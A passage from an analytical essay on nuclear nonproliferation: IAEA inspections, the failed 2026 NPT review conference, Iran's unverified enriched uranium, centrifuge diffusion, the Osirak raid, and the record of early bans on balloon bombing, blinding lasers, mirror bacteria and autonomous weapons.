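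The IAEA began to use satellite photographs and intelligence from member states, and in 1997 its board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol. A country that adopts it has to report much more, including work that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit places outside declared facilities at short notice. If the evidence is good enough, the IAEA can conclude that a country has no undeclared material, which it could not credibly do before. That conclusion applied to 65 countries in 2014.

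The protocol is voluntary, so the countries that most worry their neighbours can decline it. In 2014 it was in force in 118 of the treaty's 184 non-nuclear members, but not in Iran, Syria, Algeria or Egypt. The total has since reached about 140. Even with the protocol, inspectors struggle to find small centrifuge plants. Acton considered this the agency's biggest technical challenge.

Governments have also been reluctant to strengthen the system further. Since 2012 Russia has objected to the IAEA's use of intelligence, arguing that Western governments could use it to mislead the agency and justify an attack. Many countries found this persuasive after the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. When Acton wrote in 2016, the IAEA's board had not even considered proposals to update the protocol's list of equipment that countries must report, although it could change the list without every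 member's agreement.

Yet inspectors have caught violators who obstructed them. Acton notes that the agency found North Korea in breach of its obligations in 1994 and Iran in 2005, before either had a bomb. North Korea first tested one in 2006, so other governments had about twelve years of warning, but they could not agree on a response that stopped the programme.

### The system in late 2026

Members of the treaty meet about every five years to review it. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed final document, the third failure in a row. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian nuclear power plant it had occupied. This time the main dispute was over Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and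 Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence ruling out an Iranian bomb. Iran refused, and complained that an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites was no longer in the draft. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the document forward for adoption.

The members could not agree to adopt even the paragraphs on improving future reviews. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames Russia, China and Iran for blocking their adoption. The five recognised nuclear powers did, however, work together to remove from the draft specific commitments to reduce their own arsenals.

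Members remain legally bound by the treaty when a review conference fails. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) puts the membership at 191 states, including North Korea, which announced in 2003 that it was leaving. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. Inspections also continue, and the next conference is due in 2031. Viet nevertheless called a third failure "disastrous". Failure is most likely to hinder future improvements, since countries asked to accept more inspection can point to how little the nuclear powers have offered in return.

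The loss of access in Iran is more immediately serious. Inspectors have not been able to visit its key nuclear facilities since Israel and the United States attacked some of them in June 2025. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, an IAEA report of 13 November 2026 recorded one visit in September, to the Bushehr power station, and no access elsewhere. The agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. Its board had already referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years.

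The IAEA's last estimate, for 13 June 2025, was that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. That contains roughly ten times the uranium-235 that the agency treats as possibly enough for one bomb, though Iran would normally have to enrich it further first. Nobody outside Iran can now be sure where it all is. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) adds that the agency does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared the day before the attacks began. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day.

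This is not evidence that Iran is making a bomb. Iran denies wanting one, and Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in October that there was no sign of attempts to repair or rebuild the damaged sites. But an Iranian deputy foreign minister has ruled out inspections there until the war that began in February 2026 ends permanently and Iran's other conditions are met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi Rules Out Confirming Iran's Nuclear Work Is Peaceful Without Inspectors* (2026). By November the agency had been unable to track the enriched uranium for nearly 18 months. If inspectors return and find less than 440.9 kilograms, they will have to work out whether the strikes destroyed or buried the rest or Iran moved it.

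## Checking what kept the number of nuclear states low

Controls on nuclear material became stricter over the same decades in which the number of nuclear-armed states rose only to nine. Restricting access to the material may have kept the number low, but so may a lack of interest in the bomb, the protection or threats of a powerful ally, or the difficulty of the work. If restricting access was the main reason, governments might be able to hold back another weapon by controlling a bottleneck in its production. But if most countries did not want the bomb, controlling a bottleneck may be much less effective against a weapon that many do want.

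One check is to look at countries that obtained enriched uranium or plutonium. If a lack of this material had been holding them back, most of them should have gone on to build weapons.

### Twenty centrifuge programmes

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied countries that had tried to build gas centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 concentrates near the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only a little, so a plant passes it through many in turn. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former State Department adviser, collected the histories of programmes in about twenty countries and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen, including Pakistan and Iran.

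He concluded that technology had once been a real barrier but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary industry gained the capabilities a basic centrifuge requires. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he counted 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and equipment, resources that many or most developing countries could arguably now match. Jenkins, citing the same study, reports that 13 of 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help. The two counts may measure different things, but both come to about two thirds.

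*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) reproduces Kemp's comparison of centrifuge plants with the wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which employed some 12,000 people and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria and make enough uranium for one bomb a year. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014, far less than Acton's estimate of a few hundred million. Brazil's programme was closer to Acton's estimate, having cost about $250 million to develop by 2005, although it had grown well beyond a minimal plant. Even Acton's estimate would not deter many governments that seriously wanted a bomb.

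The United States had tried to deny Brazil centrifuges from the start. In the 1950s Brazil wanted to buy some from a German firm, and the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Vault Home* records that American occupation authorities blocked the sale, although the machines would have needed many years to produce enough uranium for a bomb. Brazil had German centrifuges running by March 1959 anyway. In 1960 Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, described a much better design in an unclassified report for the US government. The head of Iraq's later centrifuge programme said he got a copy of the report from an Italian on the original distribution list.

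Most countries that mastered the centrifuge never built a bomb. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp explains that countries such as Italy and Sweden probably valued their ties with the United States and others more than a weapon they did not urgently need. He wants governments to focus mainly on the threats and the desire for status that lead states to seek the bomb. He would still keep export controls, because they make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges or take other routes to a bomb.

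This is strong evidence that most countries without nuclear weapons could have made the material for them. It is much weaker evidence about why they didn't build weapons. Kemp settled on motives as the explanation largely by ruling out technology, and he wrote that the specific causes of abstention were beyond the scope of his article. A country with centrifuges may also have held back because it expected inspectors to notice or the United States to punish it. Either would be a success for nonproliferation policy, but not for efforts to deny countries the technology.

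The programmes that mattered most may also have differed from the average. Australia and the Netherlands had good engineers but little wish for a bomb, whereas Libya and Iraq wanted one but struggled to run a research programme. Kemp accepts that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed for this reason, and that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse. Denying countries technology may therefore have had little effect on most of the twenty but considerably hindered the few it was meant to stop.

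### How a stolen design can slow a programme

Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, explains why getting hold of a technology is often not enough. He divides its spread into four stages:

- **Diffusion:** new users gain access to the technology. Export controls, better security and sabotage can limit this.
- **Adoption:** they put it into production. Many fail here because they lack tacit knowledge, suitable materials or competent organisations.
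- **Integration:** they reorganise their existing systems around it. Poor management can prevent this, and so can a government's lukewarm interest in the result.
- **Stabilisation:** other states try to contain or reverse the effects, for example through arms control.

Montgomery's main example is A. Q. Khan, who took centrifuge plans from Urenco in the 1970s and later sold equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery argues that Khan slowed down most of the programs he supplied, although he is usually thought to have given them all a short cut. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. Pakistan had been planning a simple centrifuge with a single rotor that would spin below its critical speed, the speed at which vibrations can destroy it. Khan's design joined several rotors together and had to run above that speed, so Pakistan had to redo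 its enrichment plans.

Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its design, while countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves took an average of two. The four-year gap probably overstates how much the stolen plans delayed Pakistan, because some of the countries in the average had much stronger industries, and Pakistan might well have needed more than two years for the simple design too. The figures also cover only the centrifuge, and a country still has to build a plant and a weapon.

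Iran and Libya inherited the same difficulties. Khan himself said they lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how. Iran recognised that the design was poor but could not test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009.

Buying from Khan also exposed his customers, because they all used the same parts and investigators knew what to look for. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that he was supplying Libya. In 2003 they tracked a shipment from the factory to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and had the ship intercepted. Knowledge of the centrifuges later helped saboteurs attack Iran's, most famously with the Stuxnet computer virus.

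Montgomery seems too generous in calling the spread of centrifuges a success for nonproliferation. Pakistan got its bomb, and Iran developed a stolen design into the enrichment programme that its enemies were still trying to destroy more than twenty years later. North Korea chose a better centrifuge, probably made the parts itself by 2009, and gained a second source of bomb material. Its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan did not bring it forward. To show that Khan slowed proliferation overall, Montgomery would need to know that Iran and Libya would otherwise have developed simpler machines of their own, and Libya, at least, probably would not have managed it.

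Kemp and Montgomery also disagree about how likely others are to notice a secret plant. Kemp considers small centrifuge plants extremely hard to detect. Montgomery points out that a building full of centrifuges gives off heat, which probably helped outsiders find a secret North Korean plant at Kangson. Purchases can also reveal a programme, though not reliably. North Korea's order for aluminium tubes did indicate enrichment, but the Iraqi tubes that American officials cited as evidence of it before the 2003 invasion were for rockets.

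Even good intelligence did not always lead to action. In *Moving Beyond Pretense*, Sokolski complains that the United States held intelligence about Khan without acting on it and acted very late on what it knew of North Korean enrichment. In those cases denial gave other governments time to act, but they wasted some of it.

### Treaty, sanctions and allies

Political scientists have also compared many countries to see which policies go with fewer nuclear programmes. This is difficult because countries choose whether to join a treaty, and those that do not want the bomb may be more likely to join. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 countries have no interest in the bomb and 20 are tempted, and that 40% of the tempted countries start a programme whether or not they join. If 95 of the uninterested countries and five of the tempted ones join, two of the 100 members (2%) and six of the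 20 non-members (30%) start a programme. The treaty then looks very effective, even though the same eight countries would have started programmes without it.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu used data from 1970 to 2000 and adjusted statistically for the fact that states choose whether to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a raw comparison of members and non-members, but no adjustment can fully capture how much a government wants the bomb, because governments hide their intentions. By 2000 nearly every country had joined, and the few outside, such as India, Israel and Pakistan, were unusual in other ways.

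Sanctions have a poor record against nuclear weapons programmes that are already under way. Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that this record is misleading, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. In the late 1970s, Congress made American threats more credible by writing sanctions into law. Miller studied countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and found that, after that change, those that depended heavily on the United States were deterred from starting programmes. The governments that still tried were isolated and had less to lose, so sanctions mostly fell on those least likely to give in.

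Miller's argument fits the pattern well, but in the same years the Non-Proliferation Treaty also gained members and exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Countries that relied on American trade often relied on American protection too, so it is hard to tell which of the two they feared losing.

Lisa Langdon Koch argues in *Frustration and Delay* (2019) that export controls slow the nuclear programmes they fail to prevent, and that this delay is important in itself. Measuring delay is a fairer test of controls than asking whether they stopped every determined buyer, but nobody can observe how long the same programme would have taken with an open market. Bad management also slows programmes. Montgomery notes that personal dictatorships seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments and succeed less often, so a slow programme in such a country is weak evidence that export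 controls worked.

Alliances also seem to have helped keep the number low. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber combined statistics with a study of South Korea and found that countries with a security guarantee were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Protectors tend to give guarantees to countries in danger, which have more reason than most to want a bomb, so simply comparing countries with and without guarantees may understate the effect.

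South Korea also shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a security guarantee. It began a weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing about 20,000 troops from the country. The United States then pressed it to cancel the purchase of a French reprocessing plant and made clear that the alliance depended on it. South Korea backed down, but the United States had reassured it, threatened it and denied it the plant, and any one of these might have been enough.

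All these studies rest on few cases. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons of their own, and a few decisions about how to classify a country can change the result. For example, if three of 60 protected countries and 12 of 90 unprotected ones pursued the bomb, the rates would be 5% and 13%. Moving two of the 12 into the protected group would change the rates to 8% and 11%, removing most of the difference. Real cases are often hard to classify. When Pakistan began its programme in 1972, it belonged to two American-backed alliances, but neither had prevented its defeat by India the month before.

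### The raid on Osirak

Force is the most direct kind of denial. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France but not yet started up. People often cite the raid as proof that bombing can stop a nuclear programme, since Iraq never got a bomb.

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to reassess the raid and found that it triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed. The programme had to enrich uranium, which was slower and harder than using a reactor, and its managers were very inefficient. Iraq was nevertheless on the threshold of being able to build a bomb a decade later, and only the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the work.

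How much time Israel gained by bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 depends on what Saddam Hussein would have done with the reactor. He was at war with Iran and might have ordered a weapons programme during the 1980s even without the raid. If so, losing the reactor probably delayed him. But to make plutonium there, he would have had to work in front of French technicians and international inspectors, or expel them and cause alarm abroad. After the raid, Iraq replaced the reactor with work at sites that outsiders did not know about.

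The timing supports Braut-Hegghammer's claim that the raid changed Saddam's priorities, but it does not prove that he would have held back from seeking a bomb without it. The claim that the raid stopped Iraq is harder to defend, because Iraq was much closer to a bomb ten years after the raid than before it.

### The strikes on Iran

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that all of Iran's enrichment plants were destroyed or badly damaged except the one at Isfahan, which inspectors have never seen.

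Estimates of the delay varied widely. A leaked preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at months. About a week later, a Pentagon spokesman said it was one to two years, probably closer to two. Rafael Grossi of the IAEA thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months.

These estimates may not all measure the same thing. Iran might need years to rebuild an industry with thousands of centrifuges, but a small hidden plant could finish enriching the uranium that was already at 60%. In February 2026 the IAEA and Western governments believed most of this uranium had survived, and diplomats said much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. The strikes may therefore have set back Iran's industry by years, but its quickest route to a single bomb by much less if Iran can reach the uranium and has enough working centrifuges.

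The strikes also left outsiders knowing less. Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should check such highly enriched material every month. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that the agency was instead studying commercial satellite images, which showed regular traffic around the tunnel entrance at Isfahan. The agency had also seen activity at the bombed plants at Natanz and Fordow but could not tell its purpose.

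Bombing and renewed UN sanctions were both meant to limit Iran's nuclear programme, but both contributed to inspectors' loss of access. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade* reports that Iran and the IAEA reached an agreement in Cairo in September 2025, and that inspectors visited several undamaged facilities. Later that month, European governments brought back UN sanctions, partly because Iran had not resumed full cooperation. Iran then stopped implementing the agreement.

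In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that ordinary safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" after the attacks and threats against it. Talks with the United States in Geneva ended that month without a deal, and war broke out again before March. JNS's *IAEA ‘can’t provide any information’ on Tehran’s enriched uranium* reported in June that President Trump still wanted Iran to hand over its enriched uranium. In November the IAEA did not know whether the uninspected plant at Isfahan contained nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still demanding access on 19 November.

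It is too early to say how the strikes affected Iran's motives. In March 2025 US intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was not building a bomb and that its supreme leader had not restarted the weapons programme suspended in 2003. Israel said Iran was moving towards a bomb. The attacks gave Iranian leaders a stronger reason to want a deterrent, but also showed them that Israel and the United States would use force to stop them from getting one. Their refusal to admit inspectors could mean they are hiding weapons work, withholding access to use it in negotiations, or trying not to reveal targets for the next strike.

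Almost a year and a half after the first strikes, nobody had produced public evidence of an Iranian bomb. But the strikes may not have delayed a bomb by that long, because if Iran had not decided to build one, some or all of that time would have passed without a bomb anyway.

### What the cases can separate

Ten countries are widely thought to have sought nuclear weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The table leaves out countries such as Brazil and Argentina, whose intentions were less clear.

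| Country | Treaty member during its programme | American defence commitment | Nuclear sites bombed | Built a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pakistan | No | Partial | No | Yes |
| South Africa | No | No | No | Yes |
| North Korea | Until 2003 | No | No | Yes |
| Iraq | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Iran | Yes | No | Yes | None known |
| Syria | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Libya | Yes | No | No | No |
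| South Korea | From 1975 | Yes | No | No |
| Taiwan | Yes | Until 1980 | No | No |

Countries that joined the treaty, had a full American commitment or had their nuclear sites bombed were less likely to build a bomb, but they also differed from other countries in ways that could explain this. All three countries that stayed outside the treaty built bombs, and only one of the seven members did. But the three outsiders, India, Pakistan and South Africa, stayed out partly because they wanted to keep the option of a bomb. Neither of the two countries with a full American commitment, South Korea and Taiwan, built one, but both depended on the United States for trade and nuclear supplies as well as defence. As far as anyone knows, none of the three countries whose nuclear sites were bombed built one either. However, governments are more willing to bomb a country that cannot hit back hard. North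 Korea could devastate Seoul with ordinary artillery, which helps to explain why nobody bombed its reactor in 1994.

Six countries in the table were members of the treaty for all or most of their programmes, so it does not work by itself. Jenkins overstates the treaty's success. He counts nine members known or suspected of secret nuclear activities and writes that all except Iraq and Syria gave them up well short of a bomb. But North Korea was a member when inspectors caught it in breach, and it later built a bomb.

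Pakistan and Libya are a useful comparison because both worked with Khan's designs. Only Pakistan succeeded, so access to the designs cannot explain the difference. Pakistan had more engineers and a much stronger motive, since India, its hostile neighbour, had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Libya may have wanted its programme partly as something to trade away. We cannot tell from this comparison whether skill or motive mattered more.

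Italy, Sweden and the other centrifuge countries Kemp identifies are the clearest case. They had the technology but did not acquire nuclear weapons, so denial of enrichment cannot explain their restraint. Governments that feared a spread to 20 or 25 nuclear powers were mostly worried about countries like these, so denial explains little of the gap between those forecasts and today's nine nuclear states.

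Denial probably mattered more for the few countries that kept trying, but usually in combination with other factors. South Korea gave up before it had a reprocessing plant, while American threats still had time to work. Libya still could not run the equipment it had bought when its leaders decided to make a deal. Denial slows a programme, which gives sanctions, allies and changes of government more time to end it, so the separate effects of denial and politics cannot be measured from this evidence.

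## Seeking a ban before a technology is in use

By the time governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, the United States had used the bomb twice and at least five countries had it. Rules often come this late. Kühn (2019), in *Can We Still Regulate Emerging Technologies?*, notes that the Missile Technology Control Regime also came almost fifty years after the first long-range rockets. He therefore considered it a good sign that diplomats were already discussing autonomous weapons.

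Before a weapon is in use, no army has built its plans around it and nobody has a stockpile to destroy. But governments know less about what they would give up by banning it. The table compares four attempts to stop a technology early.

| | Bombs from balloons | Blinding lasers | Mirror bacteria | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What people foresaw** | Attack from the air | Soldiers blinded for life | Infections that immune systems miss | Cheap machines that kill without a human decision |
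| **Who wanted it** | Few armies at first, most of them later | A few armies and arms makers | A few research groups | Most large military powers |
| **Substitutes** | Artillery, with a much shorter range | Guns, and lasers that dazzle or aim | Mirror molecules made without a living cell | Remotely piloted drones, unless jammed |
| **What was agreed** | A five-year ban in 1899 | A permanent ban in 1995 | Pledges and funding rules, no treaty | Two more years of talks |
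| **What happened** | The ban lapsed and air forces grew | The ban has held | No known attempt to make them | A few reported deployments |

### Balloons in 1899

In July 1899 the first Hague Peace Conference adopted a declaration against dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". Austria had sent bombs towards Venice by balloon in 1849, to little effect, and no army depended on the method.

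The delegates at first favoured a permanent ban, but William Crozier, an American army captain, persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that the balloons of the day could not hit a chosen target, so they would kill bystanders without affecting the battle. He thought a future craft that its crew could steer might strike at the decisive point, shorten the war and save lives. Crozier foresaw roughly how the technology would develop and used that foresight to prevent a permanent ban.

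Count Zeppelin flew his first airship in 1900 and the Wright brothers their first aeroplane in 1903. By the time a second conference met in 1907, the ban had expired. The delegates renewed it until the end of a third conference, but Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan did not sign, and the third conference never took place. The declaration also stopped binding anyone in a war once a non-member joined, so it had no force in the First World War. An Italian pilot had already dropped small bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911, and German airships bombed Liège and Antwerp in August 1914.

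The 1907 conference also extended the rule against bombarding undefended towns to cover bombardment by any means, including from the air. This limit on use formally remained in place, but Scharre and Lamberth find that states could not keep to limits on bombing once they discovered how aircraft worked in war.

### Blinding lasers

Sweden and Switzerland warned in the 1980s about lasers designed to blind people, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) brought together eye doctors, lawyers and military experts to study the danger. They feared that a portable laser could silently destroy a soldier's sight from far away, and that such weapons would become cheap enough for terrorists.

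By 1995 the US Army was developing a laser weapon that soldiers could fit to a rifle, and a Chinese state company was advertising a portable model for export, but no army relied on these weapons. The United States had resisted a ban, then dropped its opposition shortly before a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The conference adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in October 1995, and the Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser.

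The protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, dazzle people temporarily or damage an enemy's sensors, even if someone is accidentally blinded. The protocol has no inspectors and does not forbid research or production. Scharre and Lamberth nevertheless judged in 2022 that it had worked remarkably well. Large numbers of permanently blinded soldiers would be hard to hide, so the absence of reports of them is reasonable evidence for that judgment.

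Low military value explains this success better than foresight alone does, since the delegates of 1899 also acted early and failed. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead, and dazzling him may be enough. But the US Army paid for a rifle-mounted laser, so it presumably saw some use for one.

The value was low partly because of the permitted alternatives. The negotiators let armies keep nearly everything they wanted from lasers and banned the part they needed least. The ban was also narrow and clearly defined. Such bans are more likely to succeed, according to the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whose work Scharre and Lamberth summarise. The early date probably helped too, because cancelling a prototype is easier than withdrawing a weapon that thousands of soldiers have trained with.

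### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms use only one form in their proteins and one in their DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and scientists who have studied the question think doing so would take at least ten years and major technical advances.

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, warned of what might follow if someone created mirror bacteria. The article had 38 authors in nine countries, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute's announcement, *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024). They included two Nobel laureates and specialists in immunology, plant disease and ecology as well as synthetic biology. Several had hoped to create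 mirror bacteria themselves. Kate Adamala, the first author, had worked towards mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

Immune systems recognise invading bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed. The viruses and microbes that limit the growth of ordinary bacteria might also fail to recognise them. If so, mirror bacteria could persist in the environment and go on infecting people, animals and plants. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to make them.

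*Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025), given to a workshop at the US National Academies, quotes a 1992 letter in *Science* which warned that mirror life would have "built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life". Yet BBC Science Focus reports that American, European and Chinese funders paid for mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. The early warning seems to have had little effect for about thirty years. The 2024 warning came with a 300-page technical report, and its signatories included some of the people who would have done the work.

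Those people were not giving up much. The signatories want research on mirror molecules to continue, because the molecules may make useful drugs and cannot reproduce. One reason to create a mirror bacterium was to produce such molecules, but researchers can already make many of them without one. Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped.

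Others have since made commitments of varying strength:

- **Scientists:** after a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.
- **Funders:** several in the United States will not pay for work aimed at creating mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Britain's main public funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that someone might misuse.
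- **Academies and advisers:** the US National Academies began a study of their own. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for international guardrails well before anyone can create it.
- **Governments:** in July 2026 the United States published a policy that prohibits several kinds of high-risk biological research. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, found in a footnote that this includes creating mirror organisms.

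Three days after the American policy came out, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out any policy on mirror life. They either overlooked the policy's footnote on the subject or wrote too early to include it, but the footnote is a modest start, and there is still no treaty.

Some scientists object to the whole approach. *Mirror Life: Through the Looking Glass of Biology* recounts an argument by Alexander Titus, who writes on biotechnology policy. He says people repeatedly imagine the worst about a new technology, call for a moratorium, and delay its benefits, but the disaster never comes. His examples include genetic engineering in the 1970s and genetically modified crops. These cases show that experts can overestimate a danger, but not that they have done so with mirror life. The benefits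 at stake are also smaller, since research on mirror molecules can continue.

Uncertainty about the biology is a better reason for doubt. According to the news site KZ24, British science advisers have noted that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade the immune system but might also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. The most direct way to find out would be to make such a bacterium, which is what the signatories want to prevent.

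*Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, by former members of a US biosecurity advisory board, points out that disputes like this depend partly on values, so more evidence may not settle them. The article proposes questions to answer before any very dangerous experiment, beginning with whether it addresses a problem that humanity needs to solve to protect itself from a significant threat. Making a mirror bacterium seems unlikely to meet that standard.

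RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) rejects waiting to manage harm as it appears, because knowledge of how to reproduce and modify a mirror organism could spread quickly once one existed. It therefore does not accept biological defence as a substitute for prevention. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises a RAND report, lists three groups who might go ahead anyway: people who reject the warnings, people who think they can control the risk, and people who expect to gain a weapon they can control. A pledge by scientists may influence the first two groups through colleagues and funders, but it is unlikely to stop the third. Two writers in Think Global Health accept that self-restraint is not enough.

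It is also unclear how much the restrictions should cover. A ban on making the complete organism would hardly hinder science. But at the end of 2025 a group set up by some of the authors warned that other kinds of research might inadvertently make mirror life easier to create. Funders can expect much more opposition if they start restricting research that is useful for other purposes.

### Autonomous weapons

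Once activated, an autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without further human action. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a ban before armies adopted such weapons. Within days the US Department of Defense issued a directive that allowed the development of autonomous weapons but required people to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. A coalition of advocacy groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, and members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began discussing the subject the following year.

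The best-known forecast came in a 2015 open letter signed by thousands of researchers in AI and robotics. They expected autonomous weapons to be feasible within years. They predicted that because the weapons needed no costly or rare materials, they would become cheap and common, reach the black market and turn into "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The signatories saw this as a reason to ban the weapons before an arms race started. But if the weapons need no rare materials, there is no obvious point at which to control their supply, so the same forecast also suggests that a ban would be hard to enforce.

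Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, thinks the forecast applies to some of these weapons more than others. It may be impossible to stop simple autonomous drones from spreading, but building swarms on a large scale may require a state's resources. The software is easy to copy, but he still sees ways to restrict it.

States that want a treaty worry about civilians and accountability. If a machine picks the wrong target, it may be unclear whether the commander, the programmer or nobody is responsible. Trager adds that autonomous weapons will be hard to predict, partly because their designers want to surprise an enemy. He also worries that attacks with them could be untraceable, and that one user could launch many at once because they wouldn't each need an operator. The ICRC wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly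 target people, with restrictions on the rest.

Opponents of a ban reply that the laws of war already apply to every weapon. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that at the CCW's 2021 review conference, the United States preferred a non-binding text, which it said would clarify what the law requires, while Russia did not want to limit its options in advance. Adevărul's *„Roboţii ucigaşi”, motiv de ceartă între ţările din ONU*, citing Reuters, also lists India among the doubters and notes that Washington had pointed to possible benefits such as precision. It is also hard to write a rule for software with so many civilian uses.

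The ban on blinding lasers weakens the argument that existing law is enough. The law already forbade weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but states still found it useful to ban a particular weapon by name. The argument that more accurate weapons could kill fewer civilians is stronger, but it supports rules that permit accurate systems and prohibit unpredictable ones, which is close to what the ICRC proposes.

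Trager thinks military value explains most of the resistance to a ban on autonomous weapons. Chemical and biological weapons were easier to ban because some powerful countries considered them less effective than other weapons they had, so cheating by others also mattered less. Autonomous weapons may eventually allow precise attacks while keeping soldiers out of danger. He recommends letting a few powers have them and getting those powers to stop the spread to others, as with nuclear weapons. That would mean no longer trying to stop the states best able to build swarms, and it would need controls like those suppliers already try to place on exported drones.

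The war in Ukraine has shown why armies want more autonomy. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so they have used drones that can lock on to a target and steer themselves over the last stretch. Campaigners don't count such a drone as autonomous if a person chose the target, but software that can recognise a tank may need little change to select one to attack. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* cites the campaign's claim that armies have already tested or deployed fully autonomous weapons, including in Ukraine. Activists quoted in Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story, are more cautious. They say a few deployments in conflict zones have involved armed drones that can strike targets independently, but there has been no widespread rollout. Outsiders can rarely tell whether such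 a drone has attacked without human direction, because the wreckage does not show who or what made the decision.

### The review conference of 2026

The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block an agreement. After the 2021 review conference, eight years of talks had produced little more than non-binding principles and, by Trager's account, a promise of ten more days of discussion. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

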